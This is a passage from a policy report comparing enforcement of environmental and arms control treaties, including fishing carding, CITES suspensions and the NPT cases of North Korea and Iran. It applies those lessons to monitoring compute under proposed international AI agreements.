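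By November 9, 2026, 163 parties had submitted plans, according to UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), prepared for that month's climate summit. The rise from 13 to 163 in 21 months without penalties is weak evidence for the managerial view that patience and help are enough, because submitting a plan takes little effort compared with carrying it out, and many governments had a separate reason to finish theirs in time for the 2025 summit in Brazil. The difficulties the committee listed probably explain the late plans better than any theory of deterrence does, since some parties lacked staff, data or money.

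The Paris Agreement is also easy to leave. The United States withdrew in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026. C2ES's *COP30 Mitigation Ambition Reflections* (2026) lists the latest withdrawal among the reasons the parties now find it harder to reach consensus.

### Illegal fishing: yellow and red cards

Fish stocks that cross borders are a common-pool resource shared by states, which makes them the closest international equivalent of Ostrom's cases. A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, is responsible for making it follow the rules, but some flag states have neither the means nor much desire to do so.

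Since 2010 the European Union, the world's largest importer of seafood, has required a certificate that each shipment of wild-caught fish was caught legally. It also has escalating penalties for countries that tolerate illegal fishing, which Popescu and Chahri (2017) describe. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first talks to the government informally. If this does not help, it issues a "yellow card", a formal warning with a list of reforms and a deadline, which it can extend if the country is making progress. A country that fails to reform gets a "red card", and the Commission asks the EU's member governments to put it on a list of non-cooperating countries. The EU then bans fishery products from that country (European Commission, *Illegal fishing*). A country that reforms later can get off the list.

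EUbusiness counted 25 procedures since 2012, six of which had led to a red card. The cases had reached the following stages by the middle of 2019:

| Outcome | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared after a yellow card | 13 | South Korea, the Philippines, Thailand, Taiwan |
| Still on a yellow card | 6 | Vietnam, Liberia, Sierra Leone |
| Red card, later lifted | 3 | Belize, Guinea, Sri Lanka |
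| Red card still in force | 3 | Cambodia, Comoros, St. Vincent and the Grenadines |

Of the 19 cases that had moved past the warning, known as a yellow card, 13 ended without a ban. That is a good record for a first step that costs the country nothing directly, although it worries buyers. Since then, Cameroon and Trinidad and Tobago have received red cards, and Ecuador and Senegal have received yellow cards.

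The penalty was believable partly because the EU could impose it without the votes of the countries it accused, and because its own fishing companies benefited when competitors lost access to the market. In January 2015, the EU banned fish imports from Sri Lanka, a trade worth 74 million euros a year, mostly in tuna and swordfish. Sri Lanka strengthened its laws and penalties and started tracking its ships by satellite, and the EU lifted the ban in June 2016.

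But most of the countries that received red cards sold only small amounts of fish to the EU. Larger exporters such as Thailand and South Korea kept their yellow cards until they reformed. The cases do not show whether they reformed because they had more to lose, or whether the Commission was more patient with them because a ban would have hurt European importers too. Vietnam, an important supplier, received its warning in October 2017 and still had it eight years later. A warning that lasts that long gives little indication of when the next step will come.

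A country moves up the ladder if it fails to fix a problem, but a country that fixes the problem and relapses goes back to the first step. The Commission cleared Panama in 2014 and gave it a second yellow card in 2019. It cleared Ghana in 2015 and gave it a second yellow card in 2021. Many of the villages Ostrom studied would have taken the earlier offense into account.

Shipowners can avoid enforcement more easily than governments can, because they can register a ship in another country. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The European Union Can Curb Illegal Fishing by Closing Vessel Registration Loopholes* (2026) describes a study by the campaign group Oceana, which found that EU citizens and companies own at least 105 large fishing vessels at high risk of illegal fishing. Some are registered in countries with a yellow card from the EU, so the EU is threatening governments over ships whose profits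 go partly to Europeans.

### Do the cards reduce illegal catches?

The evidence for reform mostly concerns laws, inspectors and tracking equipment. IUU Watch, a coalition of campaign groups that supports the cards, credits them in its *Map of EU carding decisions* with encouraging such reforms. Thailand, the usual example, rewrote its fishing law after receiving a yellow card in 2015 and began inspecting ships as they entered and left port. The Commission cleared it in January 2019, but five years later Thai legislators were trying to loosen the law.

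It is much harder to tell whether illegal catches fell. The best-known global estimate, by David Agnew and colleagues in 2009, put the illegal and unreported catch at 11–26 million tons a year, but it came before the first card and nobody has repeated it in a comparable way. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that the share of fish stocks being overfished rose from about 30% in 2009 to nearly 38% in 2021. That figure includes legal overfishing, so it does not prove that the cards failed, but they clearly have not solved the wider problem of overfishing.

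From late 2014, Indonesia banned foreign-built vessels from fishing in its waters, banned the transfer of catches at sea, and seized and sank hundreds of boats, most of them foreign. Owners got no warning or second chance. In a 2018 study, Reniel Cabral and colleagues used satellite data to show that foreign fishing fell by more than 90% and total fishing by at least a quarter. The policy worked because Indonesia controlled the waters and its navy was far stronger than the boats. It shows that a severe first penalty can sharply reduce fishing if the authorities can catch and overpower offenders.

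### Tuna quotas that carried a rising penalty

One fishery treaty imposes harsher penalties for repeat violations. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets national quotas for bluefin tuna, which can sell for thousands of dollars each. Under a 1996 rule, a country that exceeds its quota has the excess deducted from a later quota. If it exceeds its quota in two consecutive periods, ICCAT can deduct at least 125% of the excess and, if necessary, recommend trade restrictions.

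This is close to a textbook ladder, and for a decade it did not protect the fish. In 2007 the total quota for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean was 29,500 tons. The countries reported catching about 35,000, but ICCAT's scientists estimated the true catch at around 61,000 after looking at the size of the fleet and the fish on the market. A deduction based on reported catches would have covered less than a fifth of the real excess:

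reported excess: 35,000 − 29,500 = 5,500 tons

estimated excess: 61,000 − 29,500 = 31,500 tons

Even a 125% deduction would have taken back only about 6,900 tons, so a fleet that hid most of its catch still gained far more than it lost.

The fishery improved after ICCAT cut the quota to 13,500 tons for 2010, shortened the season, put observers on large boats and required documents tracking each fish to the buyer. By 2023 the stock had recovered enough for a quota of about 40,000 tons. A few good breeding years helped, as did outside pressure from Monaco's proposal to ban all international trade in bluefin under CITES. The proposal failed in March 2010, but the governments that defended ICCAT had to show that it could do its job. The measures that exposed hidden catches were probably more important than the size of the deduction.

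### Suspending the wildlife trade

CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, regulates trade through permits. When a country appears not to be complying, the Standing Committee, a group of member governments, usually starts with questions, advice and a deadline. If the country does not respond, the committee can recommend that all members suspend commercial trade with it, either in one species or in everything the treaty covers. Common reasons for suspension are a lack of proper laws or a failure to file annual reports for several years.

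These suspensions can produce new laws quickly. Thailand lost its CITES trade in April 1991, passed a wildlife act in early 1992 and regained the trade that April. Italy, a big market for reptile skins, also had to tighten its controls after a suspension in 1992. Such cases show the committee will act against countries with a sizable trade. Good counts of how often suspensions reduced illegal trade, as opposed to changing the law, are hard to find.

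In March 2023, CITES suspended Mexico's exports of all CITES species, including valuable products such as crocodile skins and cacti, because Mexico had not produced an adequate plan to stop totoaba poaching in the Gulf of California. The totoaba is a fish whose swim bladder sells for high prices in China, and the nets poachers set for it drown the vaquita, the world's rarest porpoise. Mexico submitted a better plan, and CITES lifted the suspension after less than three weeks. By then only about ten vaquitas were left. The suspension got Mexico to write the plan, but keeping nets out of the water depended on patrols for years afterward.

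A country gains little by leaving CITES, because members may trade with a non-member only if it provides documents comparable to CITES permits. The United Arab Emirates left in 1988, after other members had suspended trade with it, and rejoined in 1990.

### Were the obligations simply cheap?

Downs and colleagues would expect high compliance wherever a treaty requires little, and much of this record fits their argument. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett cites US government estimates from the 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits. The estimated benefit was about $1.4 trillion even if the United States cut CFCs unilaterally. A country with those payoffs has no reason to cheat and hardly needs a treaty. A United Nations handbook on the protocol likewise attributes most of the early cuts in industrialized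 countries to alternative technologies and ozone-friendly policies, but it adds that compliance has been challenging for every party, particularly smaller and poorer ones.

The Kyoto Protocol's record looks similar. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part fully in the first commitment period complied, although nine of them emitted more than their limit and had to use the protocol's trading mechanisms. But Russia, Ukraine and much of eastern Europe complied without effort, because their economies had collapsed after 1990 and left their emissions far below their limits. Their surplus allowances helped keep prices low for other countries.

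The objection is weaker for the parties that did face high costs. Russia could not afford to replace its CFCs in 1995, but it returned to compliance with foreign money and under a trade restriction. Sri Lanka accepted expensive controls on its fleet to regain a market. In both cases, unlike under Kyoto, the violator wanted something that the other side controlled and could not get it by leaving the treaty or ignoring the warning.

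Starting with mild sanctions made sense in both cases, since neither breach could do irreversible harm within a few months and both governments needed time to fix it. It would have made as much sense for Canada, but Kyoto also needed to give Canada a reason to stay until the penalty arrived, such as a deposit that it would lose by leaving or a restriction on trade with countries outside the treaty. Kyoto's members had agreed to neither, so Canada could avoid the first step it would have found expensive by withdrawing with a year's notice.

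## The enforcement record of arms control treaties

A country that builds nuclear weapons becomes much harder to punish because it can threaten anyone who tries, whereas a country that overfishes is just as easy to punish a year later. The speed of a response therefore matters as much as its severity in arms control. Some proposals for AI agreements use arms control treaties as models, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

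### The steps against a nuclear violator

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. All its members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They must also declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), written for the US Congress, describes the legal steps that can follow a breach:

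1. Inspectors report the breach to the IAEA's director general, who takes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member governments.
2. The Board tells the country to correct the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council.
3. The council can demand action, such as a halt to enriching uranium, without imposing a penalty.
4. It can order sanctions, up to cutting off all trade and transport.
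5. As a last resort, the UN Charter lets it authorize force.

These penalties do not escalate automatically. Each step needs a new vote, no deadline applies, and a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto any step from the third onward. The NPT has no procedure for deciding whether a member has broken it, and a member may leave on three months' notice.

The Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has found only six countries in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. It reported Romania and Libya to the Security Council without seeking a penalty, because Romania's new government had itself disclosed the secret work of the dictatorship it replaced, and Libya had just agreed to give up its program. The Board was even more lenient with South Korea, which admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount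 of uranium. It expressed serious concern but made no formal finding. None of these three countries went on to build a bomb. They are good examples of leniency toward a government that confesses, though all three had already stopped the work.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declarations until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance on April 1, 1993, and reported it to the Security Council. The council asked North Korea to reconsider withdrawing but imposed no sanctions.

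In 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor, containing enough plutonium for several bombs. The United States considered bombing the site and then negotiated. The resulting Agreed Framework shut down North Korea's nuclear facilities in return for 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year and two power reactors (Congressional Research Service, 2003). North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT, and the plutonium freeze lasted eight years, longer than any later pause. But in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December.

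The Board responded in January 2003 with a demand and a warning. PBS (2003) reported that the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, hoped North Korea would "seize this opportunity". Four days later, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The Board reported the country to the Security Council again on February 12, according to PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003), and the council took no action. By October, after about ten months, North Korea claimed to have finished extracting the plutonium from all 8,000 rods.

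North Korea announced in February 2005 that it had made nuclear weapons. Its first nuclear test, on October 9, 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2007).

| Step | Date | What North Korea had by then |
|---|---|---|
| Board finds a breach and reports it | April 1993 | Perhaps enough plutonium for one or two bombs |
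| Board reports it again | February 2003 | 8,000 spent fuel rods and no inspectors |
| First broad UN sanctions | October 2006 | Plutonium for six to eight bombs, one test |
| Wider arms and financial sanctions | June 2009 | Two tests |
| Ban on coal, iron and seafood exports | August 2017 | Five tests, and missiles that could probably reach the United States |
| Deep cuts to fuel imports | December 2017 | Six tests, the last probably over 100 times as powerful as the first |

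The first broad sanctions came thirteen and a half years after the first finding. The freeze accounts for eight of those years. The three years and eight months after the second report are harder to excuse, because North Korea was making plutonium without inspectors and the council had been told.

After 2006 the council acted quickly, taking 18 days to respond to the second test and eight to respond to the sixth. Its penalties also grew heavier with repeated violations, as they did in the Japanese villages Ostrom studied. By 2018 they covered most of North Korea's exports, and its official exports fell by more than 80% that year. But each penalty came after a test from which North Korea had already learned, and none made it give up a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, North Korea advanced from a regional threat to a potential direct threat to the United States in 2016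 and 2017, while under scores of sanctions. It might have built more weapons without sanctions, but there is no comparable case to test this against.

Even a verbal rebuke carried the risk that a state would leave negotiations. In April 2009 the UN Security Council's president criticized North Korea for launching a long-range missile, and North Korea cited the statement when it quit the talks on its nuclear program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* (2009). It may have wanted an excuse to leave, since it carried out its second nuclear test six weeks later.

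The council also lost its monitors. A panel of experts had tracked violations of the sanctions on North Korea since 2009, including secret transfers of oil between ships. In March 2024 Russia, a permanent member of the council, vetoed the panel's renewal, and it closed at the end of April. Russia was by then buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions it had voted for, and no longer wanted evidence of North Korea's violations. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October, but it has no UN mandate.

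### Iran's slow climb

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran. The IAEA's Board first demanded that Iran cooperate. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, which uses fast-spinning centrifuges to concentrate the type of uranium needed for reactor fuel or, at much higher concentrations, for bombs. After this agreement, the Board decided not to report Iran to the Security Council.

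| Step | Date | Iran's enrichment program by then |
|---|---|---|
| Exiles reveal secret sites | August 2002 | Main plant under construction |
| Board finds non-compliance | September 2005 | Enrichment suspended |
| Board reports Iran to the council | February 2006 | Centrifuge research restarting |
| Council demands a halt, without sanctions | July 2006 | A test unit of 164 centrifuges |
| First UN sanctions | December 2006 | A few hundred centrifuges |
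| Broadest UN sanctions | June 2010 | About 8,500 centrifuges installed |

The Security Council took almost every available step in order, but Iran's program kept growing after each one. By late 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. The first sanctions came 15 months after the Board's finding, a short delay compared with North Korea's case. The broadest sanctions took another three and a half years, and the program grew more than tenfold in that time.

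Heavier economic pressure came from outside the UN. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. In 2013 Iranians elected a president who promised to get sanctions lifted, and his government signed an interim nuclear deal within months. The timing suggests the sanctions mattered, though the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran give up enrichment entirely.

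The final deal in 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its number of working centrifuges. Negotiators judged the limits by breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the limits raised this from two or three months to at least a year. The estimate counted only declared plants, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

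### Snapback

The JCPOA also tried to solve the problem of the veto, which Russia or China could normally use to protect Iran from UN sanctions. A Security Council resolution lifted the old sanctions, but if a participant complained of a serious breach, the council had 30 days to pass a new resolution keeping them lifted. If that resolution failed, the sanctions returned. Under this mechanism, called "snapback", Britain, France or the United States could restore the sanctions by vetoing the new resolution.

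The United States was the first to abandon the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The Congressional Research Service states that Iran was complying when President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran waited a year and then broke the limits in steps, announcing the early ones about 60 days apart. It exceeded the cap on its uranium stock in July 2019, began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. In effect, Iran was using graduated sanctions, which it justified by a clause that let it reduce its commitments if American sanctions returned. Iran's steps did not bring the United States back into the deal, and each one brought Iran closer to a bomb.

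Britain, France and Germany started the Iran nuclear deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, but there is no public sign that any government took action under it. That August, the United States tried to trigger snapback, the deal's mechanism for restoring UN sanctions. The president of the UN Security Council replied that the United States could not do so because it had left the deal. The three European governments triggered snapback on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before the option expired. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

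Snapback took 30 days, compared with 15 months for the first sanctions after the 2005 finding. But the Europeans did not trigger it until six years after Iran first exceeded the limits. The mechanism could only restore all the old sanctions at once, so it was an unattractive response to a small excess of uranium, and governments that still hoped to save the deal were reluctant to use it. By March 2022 Iran's breakout time, the time it needed to make the material for a bomb, was about a week. Even an immediate snapback would then have taken four times as long, although turning that material into a working weapon would have taken months more.

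By the time the UN sanctions returned, Iran had less to lose from them. American sanctions had already cut it off from most Western trade, and Russia and China rejected the restored UN sanctions as invalid. The deal might have held up better with smaller automatic penalties, such as suspending one category of trade, that the Europeans could have used in 2019 without ending the deal.

### What force achieved

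On June 12, 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council to give it what the United States and the three European governments called a "final opportunity". Israel attacked the next morning, and American bombers joined on June 21. The Security Council had not authorized force or even received the Board's report. A violator that sees others skip from the second step to the last has little reason to believe that cooperating at the early steps will protect it.

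The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three working enrichment plants. Before the attack, American intelligence estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterward the estimate was nine to twelve months, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. By this measure the strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need. They also ended inspections at the bombed sites. The IAEA last counted 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors normally check such material every month, but the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that they had still not been able to do so in November 2026, 17 months after the attack.

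Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, told Scientific American that there was no evidence Iran was close to building a nuclear weapon. American intelligence agencies said in 2025 that Iran was not building one.

Iran and the IAEA agreed on a procedure for new inspections in September 2025. Davenport (2025) reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran canceled the agreement when the Board passed another critical resolution in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and killed Iran's supreme leader. In early May the American estimate was still nine to twelve months.

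The United States and Iran stopped fighting in April and signed a memorandum in June. Under the memorandum, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision and the United States would end all its sanctions, with a final deal to follow within 60 days. The ceasefire broke down within two weeks, and the talks ran past their August deadline without a deal. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that on December 5, Iran's foreign minister said negotiations were still possible if Washington was serious, while a naval commander said the Strait of Hormuz remained closed and vowed to break the American blockade.

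Each side blames the other for the loss of monitoring. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", and that the IAEA's head said he saw no technical obstacle to inspections. Iran's ambassador replied that this reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The two sides can both be right, because Iran has a duty to admit inspectors but also has reason to fear that a precise list of what survived would help the next attack. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) noted that the agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began.

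Evidence from past strikes on nuclear reactors is mixed. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons program. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. The IAEA Board found Syria in breach over that reactor in 2011, nearly four years after the strike. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) considers the chances that such measures succeed and the risk that they provoke a dangerous reaction.

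Iraq is also the clearest example of a false accusation leading to the harshest sanction, military force, which, unlike a fine, cannot be reversed if it proves mistaken. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction, although inspectors had found no revived nuclear program. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no significant stocks of chemical weapons.

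Military force also becomes harder to use as a weapons program advances. In 1994, the main argument against bombing North Korea was the artillery it had within range of Seoul. Since 2006, anyone considering an attack has also had to consider the risk of nuclear retaliation.

### Syria's chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned its members from making, keeping or using chemical weapons since 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared sites. If a member does not fix a problem in time, the other members can suspend its rights, recommend joint measures against it or, in grave cases, refer it to the Security Council. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site in another member country, but none has ever done so.

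Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of force. That August, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400, and the United States prepared to bomb government forces. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to join the convention and surrender its stockpile. Syria declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. No sanctions regime had disarmed a country this fast. The threat was imminent and specific, and Syria could end it by handing over the weapons.

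But Syria had not declared everything. In April 2014, before all the declared chemicals had left the country, its forces were dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns. A joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the government for several such attacks and for a sarin attack that killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase within days of the sarin attack. Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal in November 2017.

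In 2018, the OPCW's members voted to let its staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Its investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons three times in one week of March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, but Syria did not do so. In April 2021, the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote or hold office in the organization.

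In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended the voting rights of Syria, whose government had gassed its own towns. It was the first suspension in the convention's history, and it came four years after the attacks in question and seven years after the first chlorine bombs. In 2023 the members took the more practical step of recommending tighter controls on exports to Syria of chemicals and equipment that could help to make weapons.

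Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Within two months, the new government invited the OPCW's head to Damascus, promised to destroy any remaining chemical weapons and gave inspectors access to sites that Assad's government had never declared. Under the 2021 decision suspending Syria's rights, those rights return once Syria declares its remaining weapons and resolves the gaps in its original declaration. Clear conditions for restoring rights are useful to a government that wants to comply, but the suspension did not bring the new government to power.

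### Treaties between two rivals

Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow had even fewer steps for responding to violations. If one side cheated, the other could protest, stop meeting its own obligations, or withdraw. The treaties usually created a joint commission to discuss complaints, but no third party could rule on them.

Protest eventually worked against a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The site was about 700 kilometers inside the border, according to Chayes and Chayes. A radar there could have helped guide a defense of the interior, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was meant to prevent. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States called it a violation, raised it repeatedly and made its removal a condition for a new treaty on long-range weapons. The Soviet Union stopped construction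 in 1987, admitted the breach in 1989 and then dismantled the radar.

The six years between detection and admission did little harm, because the radar was unfinished and one radar could not defend a country. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also wanted arms agreements that the dispute was holding up, so the Americans could withhold them. Patience was a good policy against a slow and conspicuous violation by a government that was becoming more cooperative.

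Enforcement worked less well for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty. According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in 2008. American officials raised the issue privately with Russia in 2013, accused it publicly in 2014 and imposed sanctions on two Russian companies in late 2017. By then Russia had deployed the missile. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of having launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles.

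In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It then suspended its own obligations, and the treaty ended in August 2019, about eleven years after Russia's first alleged test of a banned missile. Ending the treaty freed both countries to build such missiles, which may have been what Russia wanted. It was therefore a weak punishment, although it meant the United States no longer had to observe a limit that Russia was ignoring.

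The United States and Russia responded to each other more carefully under the New START treaty of 2010. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. The two countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. The United States declared Russia in non-compliance in January 2023. Russia suspended its participation a month later but promised to respect the limits on weapons. The United States stopped sending its half-yearly data in March, then withheld notifications about its missiles and canceled the visas of Russian inspectors in June.

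The United States described these steps as lawful countermeasures, and they fit the definition well because they were proportionate, easy to reverse, and matched to what Russia had done. Russia still did not return to the inspections. The American response deprived Russia of treaty information that it had already decided it could manage without. New START expired on February 5, 2026, and no treaty replaced it. *Nuclear disarmament, arms control, non-proliferation and security* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes the wider lack of progress to poor relations and the absence of strategic dialogue.

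### Do sanctions deter?

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that sanctions have been ineffective against nuclear weapons programs already under way, but that since the late 1970s they have deterred other states from starting one. He argued that sanctions look like a failure when people consider only the countries that ignored the threat, such as North Korea and Iran.

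Suppose that 20 governments would each start a weapons program if nobody threatened them with sanctions. The threat deters 15. The other five go ahead because they have little trade to lose, and sanctions stop only one of them. A researcher who counts only the sanctions that governments imposed will find one success in five, or 20%. Including the 15 governments that were deterred, the success rate is 16 in 20, or 80%. But if only those five governments had wanted a weapons program, the researcher would see the same cases, and 20% would be correct.

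To distinguish these possibilities, Miller compared countries by how much they depended on the United States for trade and security. American laws passed in 1976 and 1977 required the government to cut off aid to countries that bought or sold certain nuclear technology without full safeguards. If the threat worked, countries dependent on the United States should have become less likely to start weapons programs after the laws passed, while others should have changed less. Miller's data for 1950–2000 fit this pattern. The countries that still pursued the bomb were mostly isolated ones with little to lose from American sanctions.

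The cases of South Korea and Taiwan provide more detailed support for the argument. Both countries relied on American protection, and both took steps toward a nuclear weapon in the 1970s, before the threat of sanctions was well established. The United States threatened their security ties and nuclear power programs, and they backed down. The threats worked after the weapons programs had started, but the programs were still at an early stage and both countries could hardly do without American support.

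Other changes in the same years could explain part of the pattern. More countries joined the NPT, and the main exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on stricter rules. Countries that depend on the United States may also feel safe enough under its protection to do without a bomb. But that protection was much older than the sanctions laws, so by itself it does not explain why dependent countries changed their behavior in the late 1970s. Few countries have ever started a program, so any statistical result is sensitive to a few cases. Reviewers of Miller's later book found his case for American sanctions persuasive, and in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9* Julia MacDonald called it "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence".

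Miller's result gives some reason to doubt graduated sanctions. The threat that seems to have worked was a large one, made before countries had started weapons programs, and the American laws resembled a one-strike rule that the president could waive. The United States cut off Pakistan's aid in 1979 over its enrichment program, used a waiver to restore it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990 after those forces had left. By then Pakistan could build a bomb. But Miller did not compare severe threats with a credible promise of rising penalties, so his work does not show that graduated sanctions would have deterred fewer countries.

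A threat of sanctions depends on having something to withhold. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) found that countries with nuclear power were no more likely than others to seek weapons. It attributed this to the monitoring that power programs attract and their vulnerability to sanctions. Giving a country peaceful technology can therefore strengthen later threats of sanctions against it, if others can still cut off the fuel or parts.

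Governments also choose whom to punish. Kaplow (2015) argued that they judge a violator's intentions partly by which other treaties in the same field it has joined, and use this to estimate whether punishment is likely to work and how much it would burden them. This may partly explain why South Korea's secret experiments brought no formal finding of noncompliance. Treaty membership is a cruder guide to intentions than a village guard's knowledge of his neighbors, and a government planning to cheat could join treaties to look trustworthy. Governments may also be slow to punish a friendly government, whatever treaties it has signed.

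Sanctions have to end when the violator complies, or it has no reason to comply. Miller (2019) recommended making relief prompt and meaningful, with clear rules about which business is legal afterward. After the 2015 nuclear deal lifted most nuclear sanctions on Iran, many foreign banks still avoided the country because other American sanctions remained and they feared fines. Iran kept to the deal's limits but received less relief than it had expected, then lost most of that relief in 2018. Any government now deciding whether to give up a weapons program in return for sanctions relief can see what happened to Iran.

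## Who could monitor computing power

Ostrom's irrigators could easily watch one another because they were already at the same canal. The users under an AI agreement would be companies that run AI chips and the governments responsible for them, and they can't observe each other this way. An engineer in a data center can see the chips but works for the company that may be cheating. A rival government has a strong incentive to look for violations, but from outside it sees little more than a building and its cooling equipment. Neither the engineer nor the rival government is both close to the work and accountable to the other users, as a good village guard was.

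### What monitors have to find out

Under a one-strike rule, monitors mainly need to establish that a party broke the rule. Graduated sanctions require them to detect a breach early, attribute it to the right party and judge how serious it is.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warning signs that are "early and reliable", where early means before a country has gained a meaningful advantage. Graduated sanctions need the warning even sooner, because several steps have to fit into the violator's breakout time. Suppose a prohibited run takes 100 days, and the other parties need 20 days to agree on each step, impose it and see whether it works. If monitors notice the run on day 10, there is time for four steps. If they notice it on day 70, there is time for only one, which a warning would use up.

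Attributing a violation is difficult because a company from one country can rent chips in a second country from a provider based in a third. Monitors may also have to find out whether a government ordered the work, tolerated it or knew nothing about it. Mistakes are serious if penalties rise with repetition, because an offense recorded against the wrong party would increase that party's later penalties.

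Most proposals judge how serious a violation is by the amount of compute used. A training run 2% over the limit might be a counting error, but a run at ten times the limit could hardly be one.

### Who sees what

| Monitor | What they see best | Whom they answer to | Cost of watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center operators and cloud providers | Customers, hours of chip use, electricity | Owners and customers | Low, since they already keep records |
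| Chip makers | Number of new chips and first buyers | Shareholders and home governments | Low |
| Staff who report breaches | The purpose of the work | Their employer | Low for others, high for them |
| National regulators | Records and sites in their own country | Their own government | Moderate |
| Rival states' inspectors | Sites that the host opens | The rival government | High, mainly in secrets exposed |
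| Satellites and intelligence agencies | Large sites, some communications | The government that runs them | High, but shared with other tasks |
| An international body | Declared sites and reports | Member governments jointly | Moderate to high |
| Evaluators inside companies | Models, tests and some training records | Their own organization, on the company's terms | Low |

Cloud providers already record who rents their chips, how many, and for how long, for billing. Two of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) would require providers to verify their customers' identities. But the largest developers often own their data centers or are a provider's most valuable customers, so the provider would be reporting on itself or on a customer that supplies much of its income.

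Chip makers are easier to watch because there are few of them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. However, sales records cannot show what buyers later do with the chips.

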